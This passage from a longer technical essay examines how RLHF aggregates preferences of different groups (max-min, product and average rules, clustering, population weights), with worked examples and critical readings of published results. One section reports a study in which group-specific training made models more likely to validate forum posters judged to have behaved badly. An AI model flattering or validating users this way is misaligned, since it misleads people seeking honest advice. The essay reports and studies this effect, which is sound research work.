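The second test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and pairs of groups with opposite tastes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following one-sentence instructions. In one pair, one group wanted answers a primary-school child could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could understand. Another pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and a third between friendly, witty answers and unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and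 10 for testing.

With the first pair, Chakraborty and colleagues showed how a single pooled reward model loses accuracy for a minority. Their full results are:

| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

The total in each row is the plain average of the two groups' figures, so the groups had equal weight in the test data even when they didn't in the training data. If the test data had also contained ten majority comparisons for each minority one, the total at 10:1 would have been 68.9%, slightly higher than at 1:1, and a developer who tested the reward model on such a representative sample would have seen no problem.

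The policies had a different test, in which GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging once by each group's preferences. The table gives the policies' win rates in per cent. The second group in each pair is the minority at the 10:1 ratio.

| Training | Simple, expert | Concise, detailed | Friendly, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50, 60.00 | 54.50, 56.00 | 57.78, 55.56 |
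| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00, 51.97 | 53.73, 54.00 | 55.85, 52.62 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11, 45.08 | 53.96, 45.98 | 56.00, 45.00 |

Fifty prompts give a rough estimate. If the true win rate is 55%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{50}} \approx 0.070$$

or seven percentage points. The 95% interval around the unfriendly group's 55.56% therefore runs from about 42% to 69%. (The number of verdicts can't have been exactly 50 each time, since 50 verdicts give multiples of 2%, or of 1% if a tie counts as half a win. The figure 57.78% would fit 26 wins out of 45.)

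Max-min's win rate is higher than the balanced single reward's by 1.9 points in the friendly group and 2.9 points in the unfriendly group. If the two win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 10 points. The actual error is probably smaller, because both policies answered the same prompts and faced the same opponent, but even a correlation of 0.5 would only reduce it to about 7 points. It would take about 2,300 prompts to distinguish a true difference of 2.9 points from chance.

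Max-min leads the balanced baseline in all six columns, by 2.9 points on average. This is only mildly encouraging, because the standard error of that average would be about four points even if the six differences were independent, and they aren't, since each pair of columns comes from the same answers. The advantage over the 10:1 baseline is clearer. The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher in each pair, and the average difference of about 12 points is roughly twice its standard error.

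The balanced baseline is the fairer comparison, because the max-min method also had equal numbers of users from each group. The method's advantage over the 10:1 baseline could come partly from its better-balanced data. Even a clear win over the balanced baseline wouldn't show that the max-min rule helps, because the method also uses two reward models instead of one. Separating these effects would require a policy that maximizes the average of the same two reward models, which the published comparison doesn't include.

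The win rates for the friendly and unfriendly groups add up to 113% under max-min and 108% under the balanced baseline. If the two judges had exactly opposite preferences, the total would be 100%, because a response that won with one would lose with the other. So the policies must have improved something that both judges reward, such as general quality, or something that GPT-4 favours whatever its instructions. With exactly opposite preferences, the lower win rate could never exceed 50%, and a max-min policy could at best tie with the base model for both groups.

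### Predicted agreement with a consensus statement

Bakker and colleagues tested their system's consensus statements with 3,211 participants in 746 groups. After writing their own opinions, participants rated each statement on two seven-point scales, one for its quality and one for how much they agreed with it.

The statements came from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that the researchers fine-tuned on statements with high quality ratings. A separate reward model used each participant's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with a draft, and the main version of the system picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

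Participants preferred its statements to those of Chinchilla without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. In 65% of cases, they also rated the best of three generated statements above the best opinion written by another member of their group, although those members hadn't been trying to write a consensus. Participants started on different sides of the question in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, at least one generated statement was rated "somewhat agree" or better by everyone.

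That last figure has no equivalent among the win rates in the Tulu2-7B test. It shows that each person in the group gave a rating on the positive side of a labelled scale, so it measures levels and doesn't depend on how good the alternatives were.

The system's output also depended on whose opinions it received. When the researchers secretly left some participants' opinions out of the prompt, those participants' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of participants whose opinions were included. Quality ratings hardly differed between the two sets of participants.

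In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues chose statements by the average, the product or the lowest predicted agreement (the max-min rule), and then computed all three quantities from participants' actual ratings. No rule's statements came out ahead on that rule's own measure, as they should have if the choice of rule worked as intended. The only comparison that differed clearly from chance was in the opposite direction, with statements chosen by the average rule having a higher lowest rating than those chosen by the max-min rule. But if the rules were equivalent and the nine comparisons independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one difference this clear.

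Their explanation is that a statement with high average agreement usually has high minimum agreement too, so the rules tend to favour similar statements. The design also limited how much the choice of rule could matter, because the exponent affects only which of 16 drafts the system shows. In their regression, this selection step raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by only about 13%, compared with about 49% for the fine-tuning before it.

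The zero point may also have played a part. Participants rated statements, but the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons between two statements that the same person had rated on the same question, and trained the reward model on those comparisons. This discards the level of each rating and leaves each person's predicted scores with an arbitrary zero point, which can affect the max-min rule's choice of draft but not the average rule's. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the researchers' own, but this explanation suggests an easy improvement, which is to train the model to predict the ratings themselves.

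### One answer distribution for many countries

Two later studies apply the minimum and the average to survey answers. They use federated learning, in which each group keeps its data on its own machines. A central server trains the policy and sends the policy's answers to the groups, and each group returns only a reward.

The earlier study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same collection of global survey questions that Ramesh and colleagues used, with each country as a group. Given a question and its possible answers, the model has to estimate how likely a "typical group" is to choose each answer. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model has to use one set of probabilities for all of them.

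The reward for a country is the similarity between this set of probabilities and the country's own. One way to measure similarity is to subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1. The divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If the model answers 50–50, its similarity to both is 0.93. Agreement is equal and looks high, although the model is 30 points off for both countries and doesn't reflect the majority view in either. If it copies the first country instead, its similarity is 1 to the first and 0.72 to the second. The similarity scores in these studies therefore can't be read like percentages of correct answers, and differences of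 a few hundredths can be meaningful.

Srewa and colleagues compared the average rule, the minimum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low past rewards. When the reward was based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the list of answers, the three rules gave the same results to two decimal places: an average distance of 0.05 and a distance of 0.06 for the worst country. (The paper's formula defines this reward as the distance itself, with 0 as a perfect match. Taken literally, the minimum would then belong to the best-served country.)

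A second task asked the model to rank the answers from most to least popular. The score, which the paper calls a Borda reward, gives credit for each answer placed in exactly the right position, with more credit for positions near the top. A random ranking of four answers would score 0.25 on average. The adaptive rule had the highest average score, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the average rule and 0.53 for the minimum. But in the paper's table of results, the worst-country score was highest under the average rule, at 0.47, compared with 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.44 under the minimum. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, which is its average in the table.

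The follow-up paper, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), extends the adaptive rule to three small models and adds a survey of demographic groups in the US. APPA is also the name of the method. The table shows the paper's results on the global questions, with the average over countries first and the worst country second. Higher scores are better.

| Model and task | Average rule | Minimum | APPA |
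|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, probabilities | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probabilities | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probabilities | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ranking | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranking | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ranking | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

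APPA leads on both measures in every row. The largest gain in the paper is 28% for the worst-served group, from 0.359 to 0.461 in Gemma's ranking scores. The untrained Gemma model scored 0.434 for its worst country, so APPA's gain over that model is about 6%. Fine-tuning on the most common answers lowered the score to 0.329 before reinforcement learning began, and neither the average rule nor the minimum rule fully restored it.

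The results on the US survey are more mixed. In the ranking task, the worst group scores slightly higher with the minimum than with APPA for two of the three models. In the probability task, the smallest model also has a higher average with the minimum, 0.823 compared with 0.780 for APPA.

Another rule can raise the lowest score more than the minimum does, partly because training and evaluation average in different orders. Training takes the lowest reward on each question and then averages over questions, while the evaluation averages each country's scores and then takes the lowest. Training is also noisy, and the published scores have no margins of error, so small differences between the rules may not mean much.

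Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index based on how much the countries' rewards vary on each question. On the global probability task, the average rule's index is 0.0300 to 0.0302 lower than the minimum rule's in eight of nine comparisons, across three models and three similarity measures. Nothing in the formula would produce such a constant difference, so the average and worst-country scores are safer evidence.

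### Whether APPA's formula favours equality

APPA takes its formula from the family that Park and colleagues proposed, but changes it. With $N$ groups and a reward $r_g$ between 0 and 1 for each group $g$, it maximizes

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right), \qquad \alpha_g > 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

In Park and colleagues' version, a single negative $\alpha$ makes the formula favour equality. Here every $\alpha_g$ is positive, which makes it favour inequality. For two groups with $\alpha_g = 0.5$ each, rewards of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.300, while rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 give a slightly higher value, 0.311.

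With more groups this preference almost vanishes. The $\alpha_g$ have to share a total of 1, so the exponents are small, and for small exponents the formula is close to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \alpha_g r_g$$

This is a weighted average, up to a constant factor. With ten groups and equal weights, the curve in the exact formula gives a country with a reward of 0.9 about 4% more influence on training than a country with a reward of 0.5.

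APPA therefore favors badly served groups almost entirely through how it sets the weights. It keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards and makes the group's weight $\alpha_g$ proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. A group whose average is 0.02 lower than another's gets about 1.2 times its weight, and a group 0.05 lower gets about 1.6 times. When the groups' rewards are similar, with a standard deviation below about a tenth of their mean, APPA switches to the plain average. By the end of training on the global probability task, the rewards were similar enough for that switch.

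Reweighting an average can still lead to an egalitarian result, since the max-min policy also maximizes a weighted average. But APPA weights the groups unequally only while their rewards are unequal. In the max-min mixture for the running example, one group has 7.5 times the weight of the other. To keep that ratio under APPA, the more heavily weighted group's reward would have to stay 0.2 below the other's. APPA therefore narrows gaps but doesn't close them when that would require very unequal weights.

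### Agreement with a prediction

The reward in these experiments uses predictions of each country's survey answers instead of its actual results, and the survey respondents don't judge the policy's answers. Many countries have results for only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues fill the gaps with PluralLLM, a small model that predicts a group's answer to a question from a few of its other answers. They treat these predictions as a stand-in for the true answers when training and evaluating the policy.

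The results therefore don't reveal errors in the predictor. If PluralLLM pulls its estimates for an unusual country towards the international average, those estimates become easier to match, so the country's score rises and the gap between countries narrows, even though the policy is no closer to what people there think. Comparing the final policies with real answers held out from the predictor would show how much this affects the results.

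Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, do use real answers, from 59 countries in the World Values Survey. They asked models to answer as people with a given nationality and other characteristics, then measured how closely the models' answers matched the actual distribution. The models simulated people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Extra training in a particular language improved the simulation of countries that speak it, but unevenly. Preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality between countries.

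Jian and colleagues report average accuracy alongside equality because a model that represents every country equally badly would still get a perfect equality score. The 50–50 answer in the two-country example is a mild case of this.

### Better agreement for every group, and wider gaps

The level and the gap can also move in opposite directions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to give the opinions of 13 groups in the US. Unlike Srewa and colleagues, they fitted a separate set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group, so the groups didn't have to share a policy. When they compared groups with each other, such as Democrats and Republicans, they trained those groups' adapters on the same questions and the same number of comparisons.

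Agreement is the share of about 265 new questions on which the model favours a group's most common answer. The table averages the published DPO results over the four models and shows the difference between the best- and worst-matched groups in each category.

| Category | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 5.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 |
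| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 |

Every group's average match improved, but every gap between groups grew. The match rose from 40.5% to 53.4% for Democrats and from 34.9% to 41.7% for Republicans. Men started slightly ahead of women and ended behind them. When Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions, the differences in gains remained for politics, gender and marital status, but could have been chance for education and income. They trained each adapter only once, so another training run might give somewhat different gaps.

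This outcome is an improvement under the max-min rule, since the lowest score rose in every category, but it doesn't meet a requirement of equal agreement. The simplest way to meet that requirement would be to stop training the Democratic adapter at 41.7%. That would lower agreement with Democrats by almost 12 points without raising agreement with Republicans, because neither adapter's score depends on the other's. When groups share a policy, equalizing can at least raise one group's agreement by lowering another's.

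Zhao and colleagues point out that unequal gains don't prove the procedure was unfair either. The groups may differ in how far their opinions are from the original model's, or in how consistent those opinions are. Zhao and colleagues' measure counts only each group's most common answer, so it leaves out minorities within a group, as Ramesh and colleagues' training labels did.

Some effects of the training don't appear in any agreement score. Zhao and colleagues gave the trained models 200 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that they did. Training on Republicans' opinions made all four original models less likely to validate the poster, while training on Democrats' opinions made three of the four more likely to. Even if the two groups' match scores had been equal, their members would have received different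 treatment when they asked for personal advice, and a match score doesn't measure which treatment is better for them.

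## Who counts as a group

Zhao and colleagues could compare Democrats with Republicans because the survey they used recorded political leaning. The same people could be grouped by age, by region or by the kind of answer they like, and each division would give a different list of scores. Developers must choose one division before they can raise the lowest score or multiply the scores. Some start from parties that somebody has declared, some from demographic or national categories, and some from patterns in people's choices.

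### Parties, categories and clusters

Zhong and colleagues work with declared parties. A party is a persistent source of preferences, and it can be one person or a stakeholder group for which several annotators answer. A hospital that wants one model for everybody might name its doctors, nurses and patients as parties. Every comparison is labeled with a party, and the label matters morally because the welfare rule treats each party as having its own claim. Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties, their weights and the admissibility of their preferences as given, leaving others to decide who qualifies as a party.

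Demographic and national categories are easier to obtain, because surveys already record them. They group people by social position, whether or not those people agree about anything. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their conversations with language models. One general-purpose reward model correctly ordered an average of 58.6% of a country's test pairs. Further training on each country's own data raised the average to 62.1%, although South Africa's score fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. Small datasets may partly explain these results, but knowing a person's country seems to help only a little in predicting which answers they prefer.

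The best version of Oh and colleagues' own method averaged 63.4%. It discards pairs on which the country's annotators agree with the general model, which removes half to two-thirds of the data. It then gives less weight to choices that strongly contradict the general model, in case they are mistakes or would make the new model too one-sided. A max-min rule that used these reward models would therefore protect a moderated version of each country's preferences.

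Clustering needs no labels except an identifier that links each annotator's choices. Chakraborty and colleagues fix the number of clusters in advance, start with one reward model per cluster, and then repeat two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

"Best predicts" means that the model gives the annotator's whole record the highest probability. For an annotator $h$ with comparisons $\mathcal{D}_h$, the cluster is

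$$u(h) = \arg\max_{u}\ \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose one reward model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to an annotator's three choices, and another assigns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The products are 0.224 and 0.18, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster, even though the second model predicts the last choice better. The model with the highest product also has the lowest total loss, so both steps reduce the same quantity and the process converges. The result can depend on the initial reward models.

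In Chakraborty and colleagues' test with 60 simulated users, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round. This was an easy case because the researchers had created two groups with opposite instructions, so they knew to ask for two clusters. Real annotators may also make too few choices to be placed reliably. If members of one cluster pick a certain kind of response 75% of the time and members of the other do so 25% of the time, a quarter of the annotators end up in the wrong cluster after one comparison, about 10% after five, and about 2% after fifteen.

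The members of a cluster need to share only a taste in answers. People who like short answers might be surgeons, teenagers or people reading in a second language, and perhaps none of them is disadvantaged. The low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant might be scattered across clusters defined by how chatty their members like answers to be.

A cluster need not reflect a difference in taste. Suppose all annotators have the same favourite, but the careful half pick it 90% of the time and the hurried half 60% of the time. Given enough comparisons, two reward models will converge to these two rates, and each annotator will be assigned to a cluster according to whether they pick the favourite more or less than about 77% of the time. The clusters then separate careful annotators from careless ones. Since carelessness compresses scores, the max-min rule may treat the careless annotators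 as the worst-off group.

### How many clusters

Park and colleagues analyse the number of clusters, $K$, as a trade-off. They prove an upper limit on how much reward people lose, in total, when each person gets a policy trained for their cluster instead of the best policy for them alone. One part of the limit is mismatch, which measures how differently any available reward function could fit a person's choices and the choices of that person's cluster. It shrinks as the clusters get smaller and disappears when everyone has their own. Another part is estimation error, which includes the term

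$$\frac{kK\log(N_p/k)}{N_p}$$

where $k$ is the number of features in the reward model and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons per person. Doubling the number of clusters doubles this term, because the same data have to support twice as many reward models.

Their experiment used comparisons of Reddit post summaries by the five annotators who had contributed most, with 5,373 comparisons from each. A single reward model could learn from all 26,865 comparisons, while models for two clusters had an average of about 13,400 each and individual models would have had only one annotator's share. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the two cluster models predicted new choices significantly better than the single pooled model. But a "group" here was at most a handful of prolific crowdworkers, so the result shows that these people differed and doesn't indicate how many clusters a whole population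 would need.

Choosing $K$ to minimize the total loss can also leave a minority without its own cluster. If 10 people in 1,000 fit their cluster badly, their mismatch has only 1% of the weight in the average, which may not justify another reward model. Without that model, they have no separate score for the max-min rule to raise.

A model trained only on a small minority has little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) raises this as a weakness of Chakraborty and colleagues' method and proposes learning traits that the groups share. Zhong and colleagues use the same idea. They assume that $M$ parties' reward functions, each with $d$ features, are combinations of $r$ shared directions. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the squared error for each party then falls from about $d/n$ to about $(r^2 + dr^2/M)/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per party.

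That saving is guaranteed only if the parties' preferences cover all the shared directions fairly evenly, a condition that could exclude the minorities who most need the saving. If one party in 200 cares about something that no other party cares about, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Counting the same group three times

The running example has two groups. Suppose group 2 splits into three groups with identical scores, perhaps because an organization registers three local branches as separate parties.

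| Response | Group 1 | Each copy of group 2 | Product with one copy | Product with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 3.30 |

The new division changes nobody's preferences and gives no new information about anyone. The lowest score for each response is also unchanged, so max-min still picks D. But the product rule switches from B to D, because it now multiplies by group 2's score three times. If the policy can mix responses, the product rule moves it from always answering B to answering D two-thirds of the time. The average rule has the same weakness and switches from A to B once group 2 counts twice.

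Suppose group 2 consists of two equal halves that disagree about D, and that their scores average to group 2's original scores on every response.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2, first half | Group 2, second half | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.97 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min moves from D to B, because D turns out to give half of group 2 nothing. With mixing, the change is larger still: the policy used to answer D 88% of the time and now does so only about 3% of the time, with 56% for C and 41% for B. The product rule stays with B. (If a developer refitted a reward model to group 2's pooled choices between B and D, disagreement would flatten the gap between them from 0.3 to about 0.19, but D would still come out ahead.)

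The product rule depends on how many groups a developer counts, while max-min depends on how finely the developer divides them. A group's average always lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting a group can only lower the minimum for a given policy or leave it unchanged. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) likewise observe that merging groups makes max-min a weaker requirement.

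This matters most for clustering, where the developer chooses the number of groups. If a developer raises $K$ from two to four to improve predictions, one broad taste may end up filling three clusters. The product rule then gives that taste more influence for a purely statistical reason.

### Weighting groups by population

Bachmat and Livni Navon study the allocation of scarce resources such as specialist appointments, and they want a version of the product rule that doesn't change when somebody splits a group at random. Their solution is to weight each group's logarithm by its share of the population, $p_m$, and maximize

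$$\sum_m p_m \log v_m$$

where $v_m$ is the average benefit per member. Random parts of a group have the same average benefit as the whole, and their population shares add up to the group's share, so the sum stays the same. The three copies of group 2 would each get a third of its weight, and the rule would go back to B.

They also show that the formula combines two aims. If $V = \sum_m p_m v_m$ is the average benefit across the whole population, and $q_m = p_m v_m / V$ is the share of all benefits that goes to group $m$, then

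$$\sum_m p_m \log v_m = \log V - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The KL term is zero when each group's share of the benefits equals its share of the population, which means the average benefit per person is the same in every group. The rule balances this equality against a higher total benefit.

The trade is bad for a small group. Halving the score of a group that makes up half the population lowers the objective as much as cutting everyone's score by 29%. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, halving its score lowers the objective only as much as cutting everyone's by 7%.

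In the running example, the product rule with equal weights produces a policy that always answers B, so group 2 gets a score of 1. If group 2 is 10% of the population and the weights reflect this, the best policy answers A 70% of the time and B the rest, so group 2 gets 0.3. If it is 1% of the population, it gets 0.03. Population weights also reduce the share of its best possible score that a small group is guaranteed, from $1/M$ to $p_m$.

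The repair therefore gives up much of the protection that motivated separate reward models, because a minority's influence again shrinks with its size. It still protects minorities more than a population-weighted average, which would always answer A and leave group 2 with 0. The weighted product always gives every group something if any policy can benefit them all. Max-min protects groups of any size because it ignores size, so it can also sacrifice the interests of a million people to those of a group of ten.

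Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally, call this a normative choice and don't analyse alternatives. Equal weights make sense when the parties have standing as parties, as states do in upper houses that give each state the same number of seats. They are hard to defend for clusters, whose number depends on a setting. The theorems that single out the product rule and the average rule don't justify equal weights for groups, because their anonymity condition is about equal treatment of persons, and replacing persons with groups makes it require equal treatment of whatever groups the developer has drawn.

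### People who belong to several groups

A person has an age, a gender and a nationality all at once. Protecting each category separately can leave a combination of them unprotected, as in this example with four equally large sets of people:

| | Urban | Rural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Women | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Men, women, urban people and rural people can all average 1 while rural men and urban women get nothing. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, point out that $d$ ways of grouping people create $2^d$ intersections, so 20 ways create over a million. Their algorithms avoid listing every intersection by treating training as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other searches for the groups that the policy serves worst.

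Their method applies to reinforcement learning in general, not just to language models. It defines a group's score as the total reward that reaches the group, not the average per member. Rewards can't be negative in their model, so an intersection never has a higher total than the larger group that contains it, and a small intersection can have the lowest score just because it has few members. The method allows a separate target for each group, which a developer could use to correct for size.

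*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) handles overlap by letting the policy answer different people differently. The developer lists the groups in advance, and each user's answer comes from a mixture of the policies learned for all the groups they belong to. The paper proves that, for every listed group at once, no single policy applied to everyone in the group would beat the learned policy by much in that group's comparisons, given enough data. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest. A group that makes up 1% of users therefore requires about ten times as many users in the sample as one that makes up 10%.

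They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The groups overlapped and were based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus one group containing everybody. Results were measured by distortion, which is the best average rating that one policy could give a group divided by the average the group actually got. A distortion of 1 means the two are equal, and higher is worse. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which gave everyone the same policy. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning served the worst-served group less well than random choice did, even though it raised the average rating across the whole population.

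### The worst-off person

A policy can have a distortion of 1, the best possible, for a group while half the group's members get nothing. Brodkey and colleagues describe a population of two equally common types, each of which gets a utility of 1 from its own favourite response and 0 from the other's. No single policy can achieve an average utility above ½. A policy that always gives the first type's favourite reaches that average, so its distortion for the population is 1, even though everyone of the second type gets 0.

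This objection applies to any comparison of group averages. The egalitarian principle that Chakraborty and colleagues cite is about individuals, but their formula takes the minimum over groups. In the running example, max-min picks D because group 2 averages 1.3, and the average is the same whether every member gets 1.3 or half get 2.6 and half get 0. Brodkey and colleagues measure part of what the average leaves out as the difference between what members would get from their individual favourites and the best that one policy could give the group. This difference is zero for the undivided group 2 and 0.55 points for the divided one.

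Every person can be treated as a separate group. Zhong and colleagues' definition of a party allows this, and so do Park and colleagues' personal reward functions.

The practical difficulty is getting enough data from each person. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the reward a person loses to estimation error shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{k/N_p}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from that person. Their annotators supplied thousands each. With one comparison per person, as in the coffee experiment, a developer can learn a good deal about a group but almost nothing about any one member. The max-min rule makes this worse because it depends on the lowest estimated score. If 1,000 people had the same true score and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate would typically be about 3.2 standard errors too low, and the rule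 would serve the person whose score was most underestimated.

Privacy is a weaker reason to model groups rather than individuals. A reward model fitted to one person is a profile of that person, while a group's model combines its members' preferences. But clustering already requires a developer to keep each annotator's choices linked, and demographic groups require sensitive information that individual models would not need. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires a user's group memberships both during training and when answering, and they suggest that account settings and stored memories could provide this information.

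Another reply is that some claims belong to groups as such. Speakers of a minority language can reasonably want a model to write it well, and a religious community can object to a false account of its practices, regardless of which member is worst off. Oh et al. add that serving individual users well doesn't establish balance between populations. A model could satisfy 95% of its users and still have nearly all of its failures in one country.

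This reply works for a declared party or a community that recognizes itself as one, but not for a cluster whose members may not know the cluster exists. It also doesn't justify ignoring what happens inside a community. The speakers of a minority language may have a collective claim to a model that writes it well, but that claim is no reason to choose D over B when D leaves half of them with nothing.

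## How the sampling of annotators and prompts changes the result

Each group's scores depend on which members took part and which prompts they saw, because a developer fits the group's reward model to those members' choices. Even with the same group boundaries, another sample of members or prompts can lead to a different policy.

| Sampling decision | What it affects | Do separate reward models remove the effect? |
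|---|---|---|
| A group's share of all comparisons | The group's weight in a pooled reward model | Yes, though a small share leaves a noisier estimate |
| Which members take part | Whose preferences the group's score represents | No |
| How many comparisons each member gives | Members' weight within the group, and estimation error | No |
| Which prompts they see | The situations over which the score is an average | No |

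When each group has its own reward model, a group's share of the comparisons doesn't affect the policy. If a developer copies every comparison from group 1 ten times, a pooled reward model moves towards group 1's preferences. Group 1's own reward model stays the same, because the copies don't change its average loss for any set of scores. The group scores therefore stay the same, and so does the policy.

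The weighting problem recurs within each group, because the group's reward model pools its members' choices and so gives more weight to those who answer more often. In the version of the running example where group 2 has two equal halves, D gives the first half 2.6 and the second half 0, while B gives them 0.9 and 1.1. For simplicity, group 2's score here is the average of the halves' scores, weighted by how many comparisons each half supplies.

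| Comparisons from the second half | Group 2's score for B | Group 2's score for D | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.95 | 1.95 | D |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.30 | D |
| 75% | 1.05 | 0.65 | B |

Group 1 still scores B at 3 and D at 1.5. Once the second half supplies more than about 61% of the comparisons, its active annotators determine the score that max-min protects. The second half may well deserve this protection, but it gets it because it answered more questions. The switch to B lowers the first half's score by 1.7 points and raises the second half's by 1.1, so the group's true average falls from 1.3 to 1.

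A developer can prevent this by giving every annotator the same total weight, as Park and colleagues in effect did with their five annotators. But those five were the most active in the dataset, and equal weighting doesn't make them typical.

Nor do more comparisons from the same people. Suppose a group's members pick one response over another half the time on average, but their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With $J$ randomly chosen annotators giving $n$ comparisons each, the variance of the estimated rate is

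$$\frac{0.04}{J} + \frac{0.21}{Jn}$$

A thousand comparisons give a standard error of 1.6 points if they come from a thousand people and 9.1 points if they come from five. Collecting 25,000 comparisons from the same five people only lowers the error to 8.9 points. The error bounds that Zhong and colleagues prove shrink with the number of comparisons per party, regardless of how many people make them, because they assume that a single reward function generates all of a party's choices. If a few annotators represent a large party, the bounds describe how well the method has learned those annotators' preferences rather than the party's.

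Scarce data can also change who counts as worst off. To avoid relying on unreliable estimates, Zhong and colleagues judge each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the comparisons. This lowers a group's score by a margin that grows as its data become scarcer. If the margin is one point for group 1 and zero for group 2, group 1's scores for B and D fall to 2 and 0.5, and max-min switches from D to B, which group 1 prefers. A group can therefore gain from supplying fewer comparisons.

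Prompts matter because a group's score is an average over them. Suppose a policy scores 2 with both groups on every cooking question and 0 on every tax question. If 80% of group 1's prompts are about cooking and 80% of group 2's are about tax, the groups score 1.6 and 0.4. Group 2 is worse served if this is how the groups use the model. But if a recruiter happened to assign the prompts that way, the gap is an accident of sampling, and it disappears when the developer averages both groups' scores over the same prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses one distribution for the questions that annotators answer and another for the questions that the deployed model will face, and measures welfare only over the second.

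Even when developers average over the right prompts, they still need to know what each group wants on them. If group 2 has never compared answers about cooking, its reward model has to extrapolate. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee for the final policy depends on the group whose comparisons give the least information about the best policy's responses, so one badly covered group weakens the guarantee for every group.

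### Letting different people choose the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured several of these effects with real people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They aimed to match the UK and US samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants talked with 21 language models about subjects of their choosing and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

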